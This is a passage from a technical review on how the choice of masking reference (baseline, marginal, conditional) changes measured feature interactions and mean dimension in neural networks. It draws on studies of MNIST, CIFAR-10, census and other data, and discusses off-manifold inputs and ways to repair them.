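Averaging can also hide interactions. For $x_1x_2$, averaging the baseline result $(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2)$ over the data gives

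$$(x_1 - \mu_1)(x_2 - \mu_2) + \sigma_{12},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means and $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same covariance shift for the marginal reference. If the inputs are independent and both equal their means, the average is zero, even though nearly every individual row gives a positive or negative interaction. An analyst who keeps the separate values for each row can see this cancellation.

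### When the references agree

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that some references give the same decomposition under certain conditions (Theorem 2). For a linear function, the marginal reference and the mean baseline give the same decomposition, even when the inputs are correlated. When the inputs are independent, the marginal and conditional references agree, and both also match the mean baseline if the function is multilinear.

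A multilinear function, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$, is linear in each input when the others stay fixed. If the absent inputs are independent, averaging the function over them gives the same result as setting them to their means, because the average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages. This fails for $x_1^2$, which is not multilinear and whose average is the squared mean plus the variance.

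The result for linear functions is of little use here, because a linear function has no interactions under either reference. The multilinear case does include interactions, but a ReLU network on continuous inputs is multilinear only if it is linear, which again leaves no interactions to measure. Within any one of its linear pieces, the network equals a linear function. A multilinear function is a polynomial, and two polynomials that are equal on a whole region are equal everywhere, so a multilinear network must equal that linear function on all inputs.

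The difficulty remains with binary inputs. With $r = 0$, the product, marginal and conditional references all give the ReLU unit an interaction of $1/4$, but the mean baseline $(0.5, 0.5)$ gives 0, as calculated earlier. The function $x_1x_2$ has the same outputs as the unit on all four possible inputs, but the mean baseline gives it an interaction of $1/4$. The two functions differ at the baseline point, where the unit outputs 0 and $x_1x_2$ outputs 0.25. No row of data lies at this point, so a mean baseline can make the measured interaction depend on network behaviour that never affects a prediction on real data.

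Independent inputs are just as rare. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a word depends on the words around it. Both conditions therefore fail for most networks, and only a calculation or an experiment can show how much the results differ between references.

### Known functions with correlated inputs

Herren and colleagues compare four references on functions with a known formula. One of these is

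$$f = -2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 2x_2x_3$$

at the input $(1,1,1)$. Two of the references use independent normal distributions. One has means of zero and standard deviations of 1, and the other has its centre at the input being explained, with standard deviations of 0.25. A third is conditional and uses correlated normal inputs, with correlations of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, 0.5 between $x_1$ and $x_3$, and 0.75 between $x_2$ and $x_3$. The fourth is a single baseline, and the reported values match a baseline of zeros. Herren and colleagues give only Shapley values. The last column below adds the pure interaction of $x_2$ and $x_3$, which follows from the same formula and distributions.

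| Reference | Shapley value of $x_1$ | of $x_2$ | of $x_3$ | Interaction of $x_2$ and $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | $-2.00$ | 0.50 | $-0.50$ | $-2.0$ |
| Independent, centred at zero | $-2.00$ | 0.50 | $-0.50$ | $-2.0$ |
| Correlated, conditional | $-0.47$ | $-0.01$ | $-0.02$ | $-0.8$ |
| Independent, centred at the input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are identical because the function is multilinear and the inputs are independent, as in the theorem. Every entry in the last row is zero because each input already equals its average. Like a baseline close to the input, this reference leaves little to explain unless the function is strongly curved near the input. Herren and colleagues consider each of these references plausible in some circumstances but conclude that they are far from interchangeable.

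With the correlated inputs, the conditional reference shrinks the interaction from $-2$ to $-0.8$. A marginal reference with the same correlations would give $-2(1 + 0.75) = -3.5$. The two references use the same data but move the interaction in opposite directions, as they did for the ReLU unit.

Fumagalli and colleagues run a similar test with three levels of correlation. They generate four normal inputs with means of 0 and variances of 1, and give every pair the same correlation $\rho$, which is 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The target is

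$$2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

plus a little noise, so the fourth input is irrelevant. At each level they fit a regression that already contains the right terms to 10,000 samples, and then explain its output at $(1,1,1,1)$. They repeat this 30 times with different random seeds. The models fit almost perfectly, so differences between the explanations come from the reference and hardly at all from errors in learning.

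All the references agree when the inputs are uncorrelated. Correlation leaves the baseline results unchanged but increases the main effect of $x_3$ under the marginal reference, because that effect then includes the covariance of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Under the conditional reference with $\rho = 0.9$, all four inputs, including the irrelevant one, have main effects of about the same size.

For this test, Fumagalli and colleagues plot only the effects of single inputs, but one can calculate the pure interactions from the target function. The baseline is the mean, which is zero for every input.

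| Inputs | Mean baseline | Marginal, $\rho = 0.5$ | Marginal, $\rho = 0.9$ | Conditional, $\rho = 0.5$ | Conditional, $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $-2.5$ | $-6.1$ |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | $-1.0$ | $-1.8$ | $-2.8$ | $-6.1$ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.9 |

Only inputs 1 and 2 have a pairwise term in the formula. With $\rho = 0.9$, the marginal reference makes their interaction almost zero and gives inputs 1 and 3 an interaction of $-1.8$. Ranking pairs by absolute strength would therefore put a pair with no pairwise term first.

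This happens because high-order terms are split, as described earlier. With a baseline $b$, the triple product contributes $(x_1 - b_1)(x_3 - b_3)b_2$ to the pair 1 and 3. At the input with all values 1, this contribution averages $-2\rho$ over the data, because $b_2$ is correlated with both $b_1$ and $b_3$. It would be zero with a zero baseline or if the average were taken over independent inputs.

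The conditional values, by contrast, are large mainly because of the three linear terms, which don't multiply any inputs together. These terms contribute about $-5.3$ of the $-6.1$ for inputs 1 and 2.

A related effect appears in a neural network trained on real data to predict California house prices. Fumagalli and colleagues explain the network's accuracy using a marginal reference. Latitude and longitude each have a negative main effect, which means the network predicts worse given only one of them than given neither, but together they have a strong positive interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute the negative effects to the marginal reference, which pairs a house's latitude with the longitude of another house, even if the combination never occurs in the data. The positive interaction shows that the network needs the exact location, but part of the interaction's size may come from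 removing the error caused by mismatched coordinates.

### Mean dimension

A network with hundreds of inputs has too many interactions to list, so comparing references on one requires a summary. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, use the mean dimension, which is the average order of a function's terms, weighted by how much of the output's variance each term explains:

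$$\nu(f) = \sum_{S} |S| \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the term $f_S$ in the classical functional ANOVA, which uses a product reference, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output. The mean dimension is 1 for an additive function and $d$ for a function that consists only of the joint interaction of its $d$ inputs.

The mean dimension $\nu$ also gives a lower limit on the share of variance due to main effects. Every interaction has an order of at least 2, so this share must be at least $2 - \nu$. If the mean dimension is 1.5, for example, main effects explain at least half the variance.

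Like other measures of interaction, it depends on the reference. Consider a logical AND of $d$ independent inputs, each equal to 1 with probability $p$. Hoyt and Owen's formula for products gives

$$\nu = \frac{d(1-p)}{1-p^d}.$$

For ten inputs, this is about 1.5 when $p = 0.9$, 5.0 when $p = 0.5$ and 9.0 when $p = 0.1$. When most inputs are 1, a single 0 often determines the output. When most are 0, the output changes only if many inputs become 1 together, so nearly all of its variance comes from high-order interactions.

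For an image with 784 pixels, the sum runs over more than $10^{236}$ sets, but there is a shortcut that needs only one quantity per input, its total index:

$$\bar\tau_j^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - f(X^{(j)}))^2\big],$$

where $X^{(j)}$ is a copy of $X$ with a new random value for input $j$. Terms that do not contain input $j$ cancel in the difference, and every term that does contain it contributes its variance. Adding up the total indices therefore counts each $\sigma_S^2$ once for every input in $S$, which gives $\sum_S |S|\sigma_S^2$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the mean dimension.

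### The 2020 study of a digit classifier

Hoyt and Owen applied this to a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. The network was small even for its time, with one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and an output layer. Trained on 60,000 images, it classified 98.5% of 10,000 held-out images correctly. Hoyt and Owen mainly wanted to compare ways of estimating the mean dimension, but they also measured how it changes with the reference.

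Hoyt and Owen used 13 distributions of pixel values. Two were noise. In one, each pixel was black or white at random, and in the other, each was a random shade of grey. A third distribution drew each pixel from the values it takes across all the images. The other ten each did the same with the images of one digit. The table shows five of the 13, with estimates for two of the network's ten outputs. The network's last step, softmax, turns ten scores, called logits, into probabilities that sum to 1. Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension before and after this step.

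| Source of pixel values | Digit 0, probability | Digit 0, logit | Digit 1, probability | Digit 1, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white noise | 11.07 | 1.66 | 936.04 | 1.76 |
| Grey noise | 6.92 | 1.65 | 4,108.99 | 1.62 |
| All images | 8.77 | 1.79 | 4.68 | 1.77 |
| Images of 0 | 3.52 | 1.92 | 6.81 | 1.65 |
| Images of 1 | 36.12 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 1.56 |

The mean dimension of the probability of digit 0 ranges from 3.52 with pixels from images of 0 to 36.12 with pixels from images of 1, even though the network is the same. The mean dimension of the logits stays between 1.35 and 1.92 across all ten outputs and all 13 distributions.

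Two of the estimates for digit 1 are impossible, because a function of 784 pixels cannot have a mean dimension above 784. Hoyt and Owen explain that the probability of a 1 has a tiny variance on noise images. The estimate divides by this variance, so a small absolute error in the variance can produce a huge error in the estimate, even with the two million samples they used. The same problem could affect some of the estimates below 784. The estimate of 36.12 may also depend on a few unusual samples if pixels from images of 1 rarely produce an image that the network classifies as a 0.

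A rare output can have a high mean dimension even without estimation error, as in the AND example with a small $p$. This may explain why, as Hoyt and Owen point out, the mean dimension of a digit's probability tends to be lower when the pixels come from images of that digit.

The narrow range for the logits allows a firmer conclusion. Interactions of very high order must be weak, because with a mean dimension of 1.92, terms with 100 or more pixels account for less than 1% of the variance. The share from main effects is less certain, since they explain at least 65% of the variance where the mean dimension is 1.35 but are guaranteed to explain only 8% where it is 1.92. Hoyt and Owen also note that a few large high-order interactions could exist without dominating the function.

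All 13 distributions are product references. Even when the values came from images of a single digit, Hoyt and Owen drew each pixel independently, so the sampled images look like noisy smudges rather than handwriting. They considered the single-digit distributions the most relevant, and wrote that ways around the independence assumption would be valuable. The study shows that the logits' mean dimension is stable when the distribution of each pixel changes. It does not test changes in the correlations between pixels, which made the largest difference in the examples above.

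### Logits and probabilities

The gap between the logit and probability columns comes from softmax. If $g_0, \dots, g_9$ are the logits, the probability of digit $y$ is

$$f_y = \frac{e^{g_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{g_k}}.$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which turns sums into products. If a logit is additive, $g = a(x_1) + b(x_2)$, then $e^g = e^{a(x_1)}e^{b(x_2)}$, and a product of two varying factors contains an interaction. Hoyt and Owen attribute the higher values after softmax to this. The denominator combines all ten logits, so each probability also depends on the pixels that matter for the other digits.

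Softmax can create an interaction of either sign. Suppose a network has two classes with logits $4x_1 + 4x_2 - c$ and 0, and the interaction is measured at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros. The first logit is additive, so its interaction is always 0.

| $c$ | $F_{12}$ | $F_1$ and $F_2$ | $F_0$ | Interaction in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
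| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | $-0.64$ |

With $c = 6$, neither input alone makes the class likely, so the inputs are complements. With $c = 2$, either input alone is enough and adding the other can barely raise the probability, so they are substitutes. Changing the constant $c$ reverses the sign of the interaction, even though $c$ has no effect on how the logit combines its inputs.

This matters when comparing references, because changing the reference also changes the starting probability. In the MNIST study, of all 13 distributions, images of 0 give the probability of digit 0 the lowest mean dimension but its logit the highest. Images of 1 do the opposite. Which reference reveals the most complex interactions therefore depends on the scale.

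Softmax can also change which pixels seem to interact. Hoyt and Owen mapped the total index of every pixel for images of 0 and compared it with the pixel's main effect. For the probability of a 0, the map showed a bright spot just left of the centre, where pixels take part in the most interactions. The spot was also bright for the probabilities of 2 and 8, which suggests that the network uses this region to tell these digits from a 0. The spot was much weaker for the logits, so softmax had introduced much of the interaction.

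Logits are the better scale for studying how a network combines its inputs before the final step, while probabilities are better for studying what changes its output confidence. But adding the same function of the inputs to all ten logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a logit can contain an interaction that has no influence on any prediction. The difference between two logits, such as those for 0 and 8, avoids this problem because any function added to both cancels.

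### Estimates from real images

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, extended the work to larger networks and avoided sampling from an outside distribution. They replace one value in a real image with the corresponding value from another real image and record the change in the output. This still mixes two images, but the other values keep their original correlations.

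With correlated inputs, however, the ratio of summed total indices to variance is no longer a mean dimension. Suppose the function is $x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The two total indices add up to 2 but the variance of the output is 3.8, so the ratio is 0.53, whereas a mean dimension must be at least 1.

To deal with this, Hahn and colleagues describe each image by its principal components, which are patterns of pixels whose strengths are uncorrelated across the dataset. They add a layer in front of the trained network that turns these strengths back into pixels, so the predictions stay the same. They then vary one component at a time. They use the negative log-probability of the correct class as the output, a third scale besides logits and probabilities.

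The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. LeNet-5 is a small, early convolutional network. DenseNets and ResNets are much deeper, and the number in each name is the number of layers. The first three rows come from one experiment and the last five from another.

| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.55% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.58% |
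| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.18% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.43% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 20.98% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.06 | 21.19% |
| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.20% |

These values are higher than those for the MNIST logits, but they do not show that later networks have stronger interactions between pixels, because the dataset, the networks, the output scale and the inputs all differ. The change of inputs alone could have a large effect. For example, a function that squares the brightness of one pixel has no interactions between pixels, but it does have interactions between components, because the pixel's brightness is a weighted sum of many components and squaring that sum multiplies them together.

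Comparisons within the table are safer. The deeper networks have higher values than LeNet-5, and among the ResNets the value rises with depth up to about 50 layers and then levels off. The two results for ResNet-101 differ by 0.15, so the small differences among the three deepest ResNets may be due to chance.

Principal components are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so the estimates are still approximate. When Hahn and colleagues measured LeNet-5 layer by layer, the average for one linear layer was 0.79, which is too low for a true mean dimension. Their estimator works when the inputs are independent. On a standard test function with a known mean dimension of 1.24, the average estimate for a trained network was 1.241.

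The layer-by-layer results also show that the interactions in LeNet-5 arise at the ReLU layers. The average was about 1.00 after the first convolution, which is linear, and 1.24 after the ReLU units that follow it. At the next ReLU layer, it rose from 0.90 to 1.73.

An untrained network can also have a low mean dimension. Hahn and colleagues gave a network random weights and 200 independent normal inputs, and found a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU units and 1.05 with tanh, a smooth activation function. The ReLU value falls within the range that Hoyt and Owen found for their trained network's logits. The two networks and their inputs are quite different, but the similarity suggests that a mean dimension below 2 under a product reference is weak evidence that training has led a network to use simple interactions.

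## What happens when masking produces inputs the network never saw?

With the baseline, product and marginal references, replacement values do not depend on the kept inputs, so masking correlated inputs can produce combinations that never occur in the data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status among people makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Researchers call such inputs off-manifold, meaning they lie where the data distribution has little or no mass.

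Masking can produce inputs the network never saw even when the baseline is a real row of data. If two features are always equal, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ may both be common, but masking one feature of $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ gives $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, which never occur.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on the training data. An input that never occurs there adds nothing to this average, so the network's output for it depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the training algorithm. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes how much the network's function can vary without changing its output on the data. If $k$ hidden factors generate $d$ inputs with very little noise, the inputs satisfy $d - k$ equations, each of which sets some expression to zero. Adding a multiple of any of these expressions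 to the function leaves its output on the data unchanged. For example, if two inputs are always equal, then $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, and subtracting half of this difference from $x_1$ gives $(x_1 + x_2)/2$.

### Three functions that agree on the data

Suppose two binary inputs are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the rows. This is the earlier binary example with a correlation of 1. The three functions below make identical predictions on all the data. The last two columns give their interactions at $(1,1)$.

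| Function | $f(0,0)$ | $f(1,1)$ | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $-0.5$ |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $-0.5$ |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $-0.5$ |

Under the marginal reference, $F_{12} = 1$ and $F_0 = 1/2$ for all three. $F_1$ is the average of $f(1,1)$ and $f(1,0)$, and $F_2$ is the average of $f(1,1)$ and $f(0,1)$. The interaction is therefore

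$$1 - \frac{1 + f(1,0)}{2} - \frac{1 + f(0,1)}{2} + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1 - f(1,0) - f(0,1)}{2}.$$

The marginal interaction depends only on the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and no row of data contains either input. The product reference gives half the marginal value and a baseline of zeros gives twice as much, so both depend on the same two outputs. Other functions that fit the data can have any marginal interaction. The maximum of the two inputs agrees with the three functions on the data, but its marginal interaction is $-0.5$. A network that fits the data but outputs 10 at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ has a marginal interaction of $-9.5$.

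The conditional reference never uses these two inputs. If $x_1$ is 1, then $x_2$ must be 1, so $F_1 = F_2 = 1$ and the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 1/2 = -1/2$ for every function that fits the data. The interaction is therefore the same for a network that requires both $x_1$ and $x_2$ as for one that ignores $x_2$. In the network that ignores $x_2$, it comes from the correlation between the two features.

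### Experiments with shuffled and spliced data

Hooker and Mentch tested how much extrapolation matters for models trained on data from a known function. They generated 2,000 data points with ten inputs and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9, and $x_1$ through $x_5$ all had the same weight. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, and networks with one hidden layer of 20 units. To measure an input's importance, they shuffled its values and recorded the increase in error.

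Averaged over 50 simulations, the rankings from both kinds of model were correct when all the inputs were independent. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, both kinds ranked them above the three other inputs with the same weight, and often above an input whose weight was 20% larger. Linear regression kept the correct order because a linear fit to a linear function stays accurate away from the data. In a variant with smaller weights for $x_1$ and $x_2$, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but some error remained even with 5,000 points when it was strong.

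Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 networks on a problem with two correlated inputs, only one of which affected the outcome. The networks' predictions differed considerably more from one another away from the data, which supports extrapolation as the cause. Hooker and Mentch measured only single-feature importance, but both of their true functions are additive, so they have no marginal interactions. Any marginal interaction in these networks would be an error, and much of it would probably come from the regions without data.

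Frye and colleagues deliberately exploited this freedom. They trained a network to predict from 13 census variables whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change in its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for over 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. The marginal Shapley value of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, although the two networks had similar conditional values. Other inputs apparently carried much of the same information.

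This experiment measured only single-feature values, but the fine-tuning would also hide interactions with sex. If a network's output does not change with an input, every interaction containing that input is zero under the baseline, product and marginal references.

In another test, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the points, all the inputs were noisy copies of the same hidden binary value. The rest were outliers, in which the first five inputs followed the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five inputs the highest Shapley values. With marginal Shapley values, about a quarter of the explanations failed to do this at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds failed at the highest. Explanations with conditional Shapley values failed far less often.

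Frye and colleagues found that the detector often gave outlier scores to combinations that contained none of the five suspicious values, because mixing values from two points can itself produce an outlier. This should matter even more for interactions, because whether these combinations are outliers depends entirely on how their values fit together.

Interactions are also generally more exposed to extrapolation error than main effects. Under the marginal reference, $F_0$ uses only real rows, so a main effect $F_i - F_0$ has one term that may be off-manifold. In a network with more than two inputs, a pairwise interaction has three such terms, and a pure interaction of order $k$ has $2^k - 1$. If the errors in these terms are independent and equally large, the typical error of a fifth-order interaction is about 5.6 times that of a main effect. The errors may be correlated, so this is only a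 rough guide.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, most of which differ in their reference. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No version made participants more accurate, although explanations made them more confident. The models were logistic regressions and decision-tree ensembles, and the explanations covered single features, so the study does not show how much off-manifold inputs distort interactions in networks.

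### Networks that are close on the data

A measured interaction should ideally change little when retraining a network barely changes its predictions. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove a stability result of this kind for conditional Shapley values in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They measure the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their outputs over the data, and show that the models' conditional Shapley values are never further apart than the models themselves.

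A similar bound holds for interactions. Conditional averaging cannot increase the root-mean-square difference between two models. A pairwise interaction adds and subtracts four conditional averages, so the conditional interactions of two models can differ by at most four times the root-mean-square difference between the models.

With a marginal reference, two models that agree on all the data can have different Shapley values. Miroshnikov and colleagues construct a function that equals 1 inside a rectangle where no data can fall and 0 everywhere else. It matches the zero function on all the data, but its marginal Shapley values are not zero. Their calculation also implies a nonzero interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. At a data point where $x_1$ lies within the rectangle's $x_1$ range, the interaction is minus the marginal probability that $x_2$ lies within the rectangle's $x_2$ range.

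This can happen even when the inputs are not perfectly dependent. Suppose the two binary inputs from before are equal in 99% of rows, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each make up 0.5%. The two functions below give the same output whenever the inputs are equal.

| Function | Marginal interaction at $(1,1)$ | Conditional interaction at $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 0.495 | $-0.485$ |
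| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $-0.495$ | $-0.495$ |

Under the marginal reference, the inputs appear to be complements in one model and substitutes in the other, because half of the draws used for $F_1$ and $F_2$ produce a combination that appears in only 1% of rows. Under the conditional reference, the values are almost equal.

Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that marginal explanations are stable under a different distance that counts spliced inputs as well as real ones. This suggests training the same network several times and comparing the resulting models on the masked inputs. If the models disagree there, the marginal interaction depends on randomness in training. Agreement would show that the interaction is reproducible, although all the models may share a bias from their architecture.

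The conditional reference is stable, but the results it gives may reflect the data more than the network. Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions and measured how much each question improved accuracy. The results closely matched the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. The conditional interactions of a very accurate network would likewise describe how the inputs jointly predict the outcome, and any other accurate network would have similar ones.

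### Is masking an intervention?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal reference. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the corresponding quantities in the world affect one another. To measure the effect of an input, one should therefore set it to a value and leave the others at their usual distribution, as the marginal reference does. On this view, off-manifold behaviour is part of the function, and an explanation of the function should include it.

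One of their examples is the function $x_1$ from above, with two inputs that are always equal. At $(1,1)$, the conditional reference gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of 0.25, although the function does not depend on it, while the marginal reference gives it zero. The same argument applies to interactions. Of the three functions, only the ReLU unit is non-additive, and it is the only one with a nonzero marginal interaction. The marginal result therefore correctly describes how all three functions combine their inputs. The conditional result is wrong for all three, because it gives the two additive functions an interaction and gives the ReLU unit, which needs both inputs, a negative one.

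This matters to a user only if the network could ever receive $(1,0)$. Suppose the two inputs come from two sensors that measure the same quantity. If one sensor fails, the network may receive $(1,0)$, and the three functions then output 0, 1 and 0.5. The marginal interaction reflects a real difference in how the functions would respond to the failure. But if both inputs are copies of one database field, $(1,0)$ cannot occur in normal use, and the difference has no practical effect.

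Janzing and colleagues intervene on the values that enter the network, whereas a doctor or a loan applicant can only intervene on the world, where changing one quantity may change another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers interventions on the world for a linear model with two inputs. If a common cause explains the inputs' correlation, the resulting Shapley values match the marginal ones. If each input affects the other, the values match the conditional ones. If only one input affects the other, the values generally match neither.

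In the example, suppose that in the world $x_2$ always copies $x_1$. Setting $x_1$ to 1 makes both inputs 1, so $F_1 = 1$. Setting $x_2$ to 1 does not affect $x_1$, so $F_2 = (1 + f(0,1))/2$, as under the marginal reference. The interaction is then

$$1 - 1 - \frac{1 + f(0,1)}{2} + \frac{1}{2} = -\frac{f(0,1)}{2},$$

which is 0 for the ReLU unit, 0 for $x_1$ and $-0.25$ for $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Calling masking an intervention therefore does not determine the interaction until one specifies what the intervention acts on. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly warn against treating attributions as causal effects without assumptions about how the data arise.

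Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right reference depends on the application. For someone refused a loan, they recommend the marginal reference, because the applicant wants to know how the bank's model works. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and replaced up to ten features with their means, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

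This test favours the marginal reference by design. Replacing one feature with its mean and leaving the others unchanged is an intervention on the model's inputs, and in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly the resulting change in output. But a real applicant who raised their income might also change several other features.

Chen and colleagues' second application is biological discovery, where researchers want to learn about the disease more than the model. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to select only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it shares credit among correlated genes.

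Both experiments measured only single features and used linear models, which have no marginal interactions. But the distinction between the two purposes also applies to interactions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats the choice as controversial.

### Filling in absent inputs with a generative model

The most direct fix is to replace absent inputs with values that fit the kept ones. Frye and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each data point into a short code and reconstructs the data point from it. They train a second encoder to predict the code from the kept inputs alone. They then decode many such predictions to get plausible values for the absent inputs, and average the output of the network being explained over these values to estimate the conditional reference.

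Their alternative is to train a second network, called a surrogate, so that absent inputs don't have to be filled in. The surrogate receives the kept inputs, with a special marker for the absent ones, and predicts the original network's output on the complete input. Because it is trained to minimise squared error, it learns the original network's average output given the kept inputs, which is the conditional masked model.

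Frye and colleagues measured how well each method predicts the model's full output from partial inputs. The table gives the mean squared errors. The model is the random forest for the drug data and a neural network for each of the other three datasets.

| Data | Marginal reference | Generative infilling | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Abalone | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
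| Census | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| MNIST | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

The error cannot reach zero, because partial inputs do not determine the output. For the drug data, Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional reference directly from matching rows, and its error was 0.0436. Infilling's error was 0.010 higher, so its estimates typically missed the correct masked output by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The surrogate typically missed by only about 0.02. An interaction combines several masked outputs, so its error could be larger and could hide a weak interaction.

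The surrogate has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the same error that the table reports. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision. However, every new network needs a new surrogate, while one generative model can serve many networks trained on the same data. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues excluded on-manifold methods that need generative models, partly because these methods were too slow for a production system.

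Frye and colleagues tested these methods only on single-feature values. Ren and colleagues' masking test covered interactions in image networks, and the conditional reference did better than a zero baseline. But even perfect infilling would give all three functions in the example an interaction of $-0.5$, because it removes the inputs where they differ.

### Training with masked inputs

One can also train the network with some inputs hidden at random and replaced by a marker, so that masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar. With enough data and capacity, the network learns to predict the outcome as well as possible from the visible inputs. In the example, it would output 1 if either input is visible and equal to 1, and 0.5 if both are hidden. The interaction is again $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$, so this training gives the conditional result without anyone having to specify a conditional reference.

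The main drawback is that the explanation applies to the new network, which may combine its inputs differently from the old one. This matters little if developers plan for masking from the start, but it makes the method unsuitable for auditing a network already in use.

Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining without a feature as one way to measure its importance. For a pair of features, this would require four networks: one trained with both features, two with only one of them, and one with neither. Comparing the networks' accuracy shows whether the features are redundant for prediction, but not how any one network combines them, and differences between training runs add noise.

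### Restricting changes to the data manifold

Miroshnikov and colleagues instead put strongly dependent inputs into groups and mask each group as a whole. If the groups are independent of one another, the marginal and conditional references give the same results for the groups, and masking no longer breaks any relationship in the data. Grouping also reduces the computation, since ten groups have only 1,024 subsets, however many inputs they contain. But it can't measure interactions inside a group, and in the example both inputs would belong to the same group.

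For images, a generator can provide new coordinates. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) uses the image generator StyleGAN to translate radar images into short codes and back before calculating Shapley values. Chen and colleagues propose similar future work that would re-express a model in terms of independent underlying factors, so that changing one factor never produces an unrealistic input.

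However, interactions between codes are not interactions between pixels, and the same is true of the principal components that Hahn and colleagues used. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal one underlying factor $z$, so all three functions become $f = z$, a single main effect. The result also depends on the generator, because changing a code can still produce an unrealistic image if the generator is inaccurate or its factors are correlated.

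### Local differences near the data

The remaining repair, accumulated local effects (ALE), changes the original inputs only slightly. It divides the range of an input into short intervals. For each data point in an interval, it moves that input to each end of the interval, leaves the others unchanged, and records the difference in output. It then averages these differences within each interval and adds the averages along the range to get the input's effect. For a pair of inputs, it takes four-term differences over small rectangles around the data points, so every corner is close to a real data point.

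This does not help with binary inputs, where the smallest step from $(1,1)$ is to $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$. It can work with continuous inputs. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from 0 to 1 and typically differ by about 0.1. The functions $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $\max(0, 2x_1 - 1)$ are nearly equal on the data. For the first, some rectangles 0.05 wide cross the kink and give a nonzero difference, while the second has no interaction anywhere. Unlike the marginal reference, this comparison uses only inputs close to the training data.

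The closer the two inputs are to equal, the smaller the rectangles must be, and the fewer data points each contains. If the inputs are exactly equal, every rectangle has corners off the manifold, though they can be very close to it. Local differences also miss anything further away. Hooker and Mentch point out that methods restricted to the neighbourhood of the data can overlook a threshold in a region without data, even if crossing it would change the prediction considerably.

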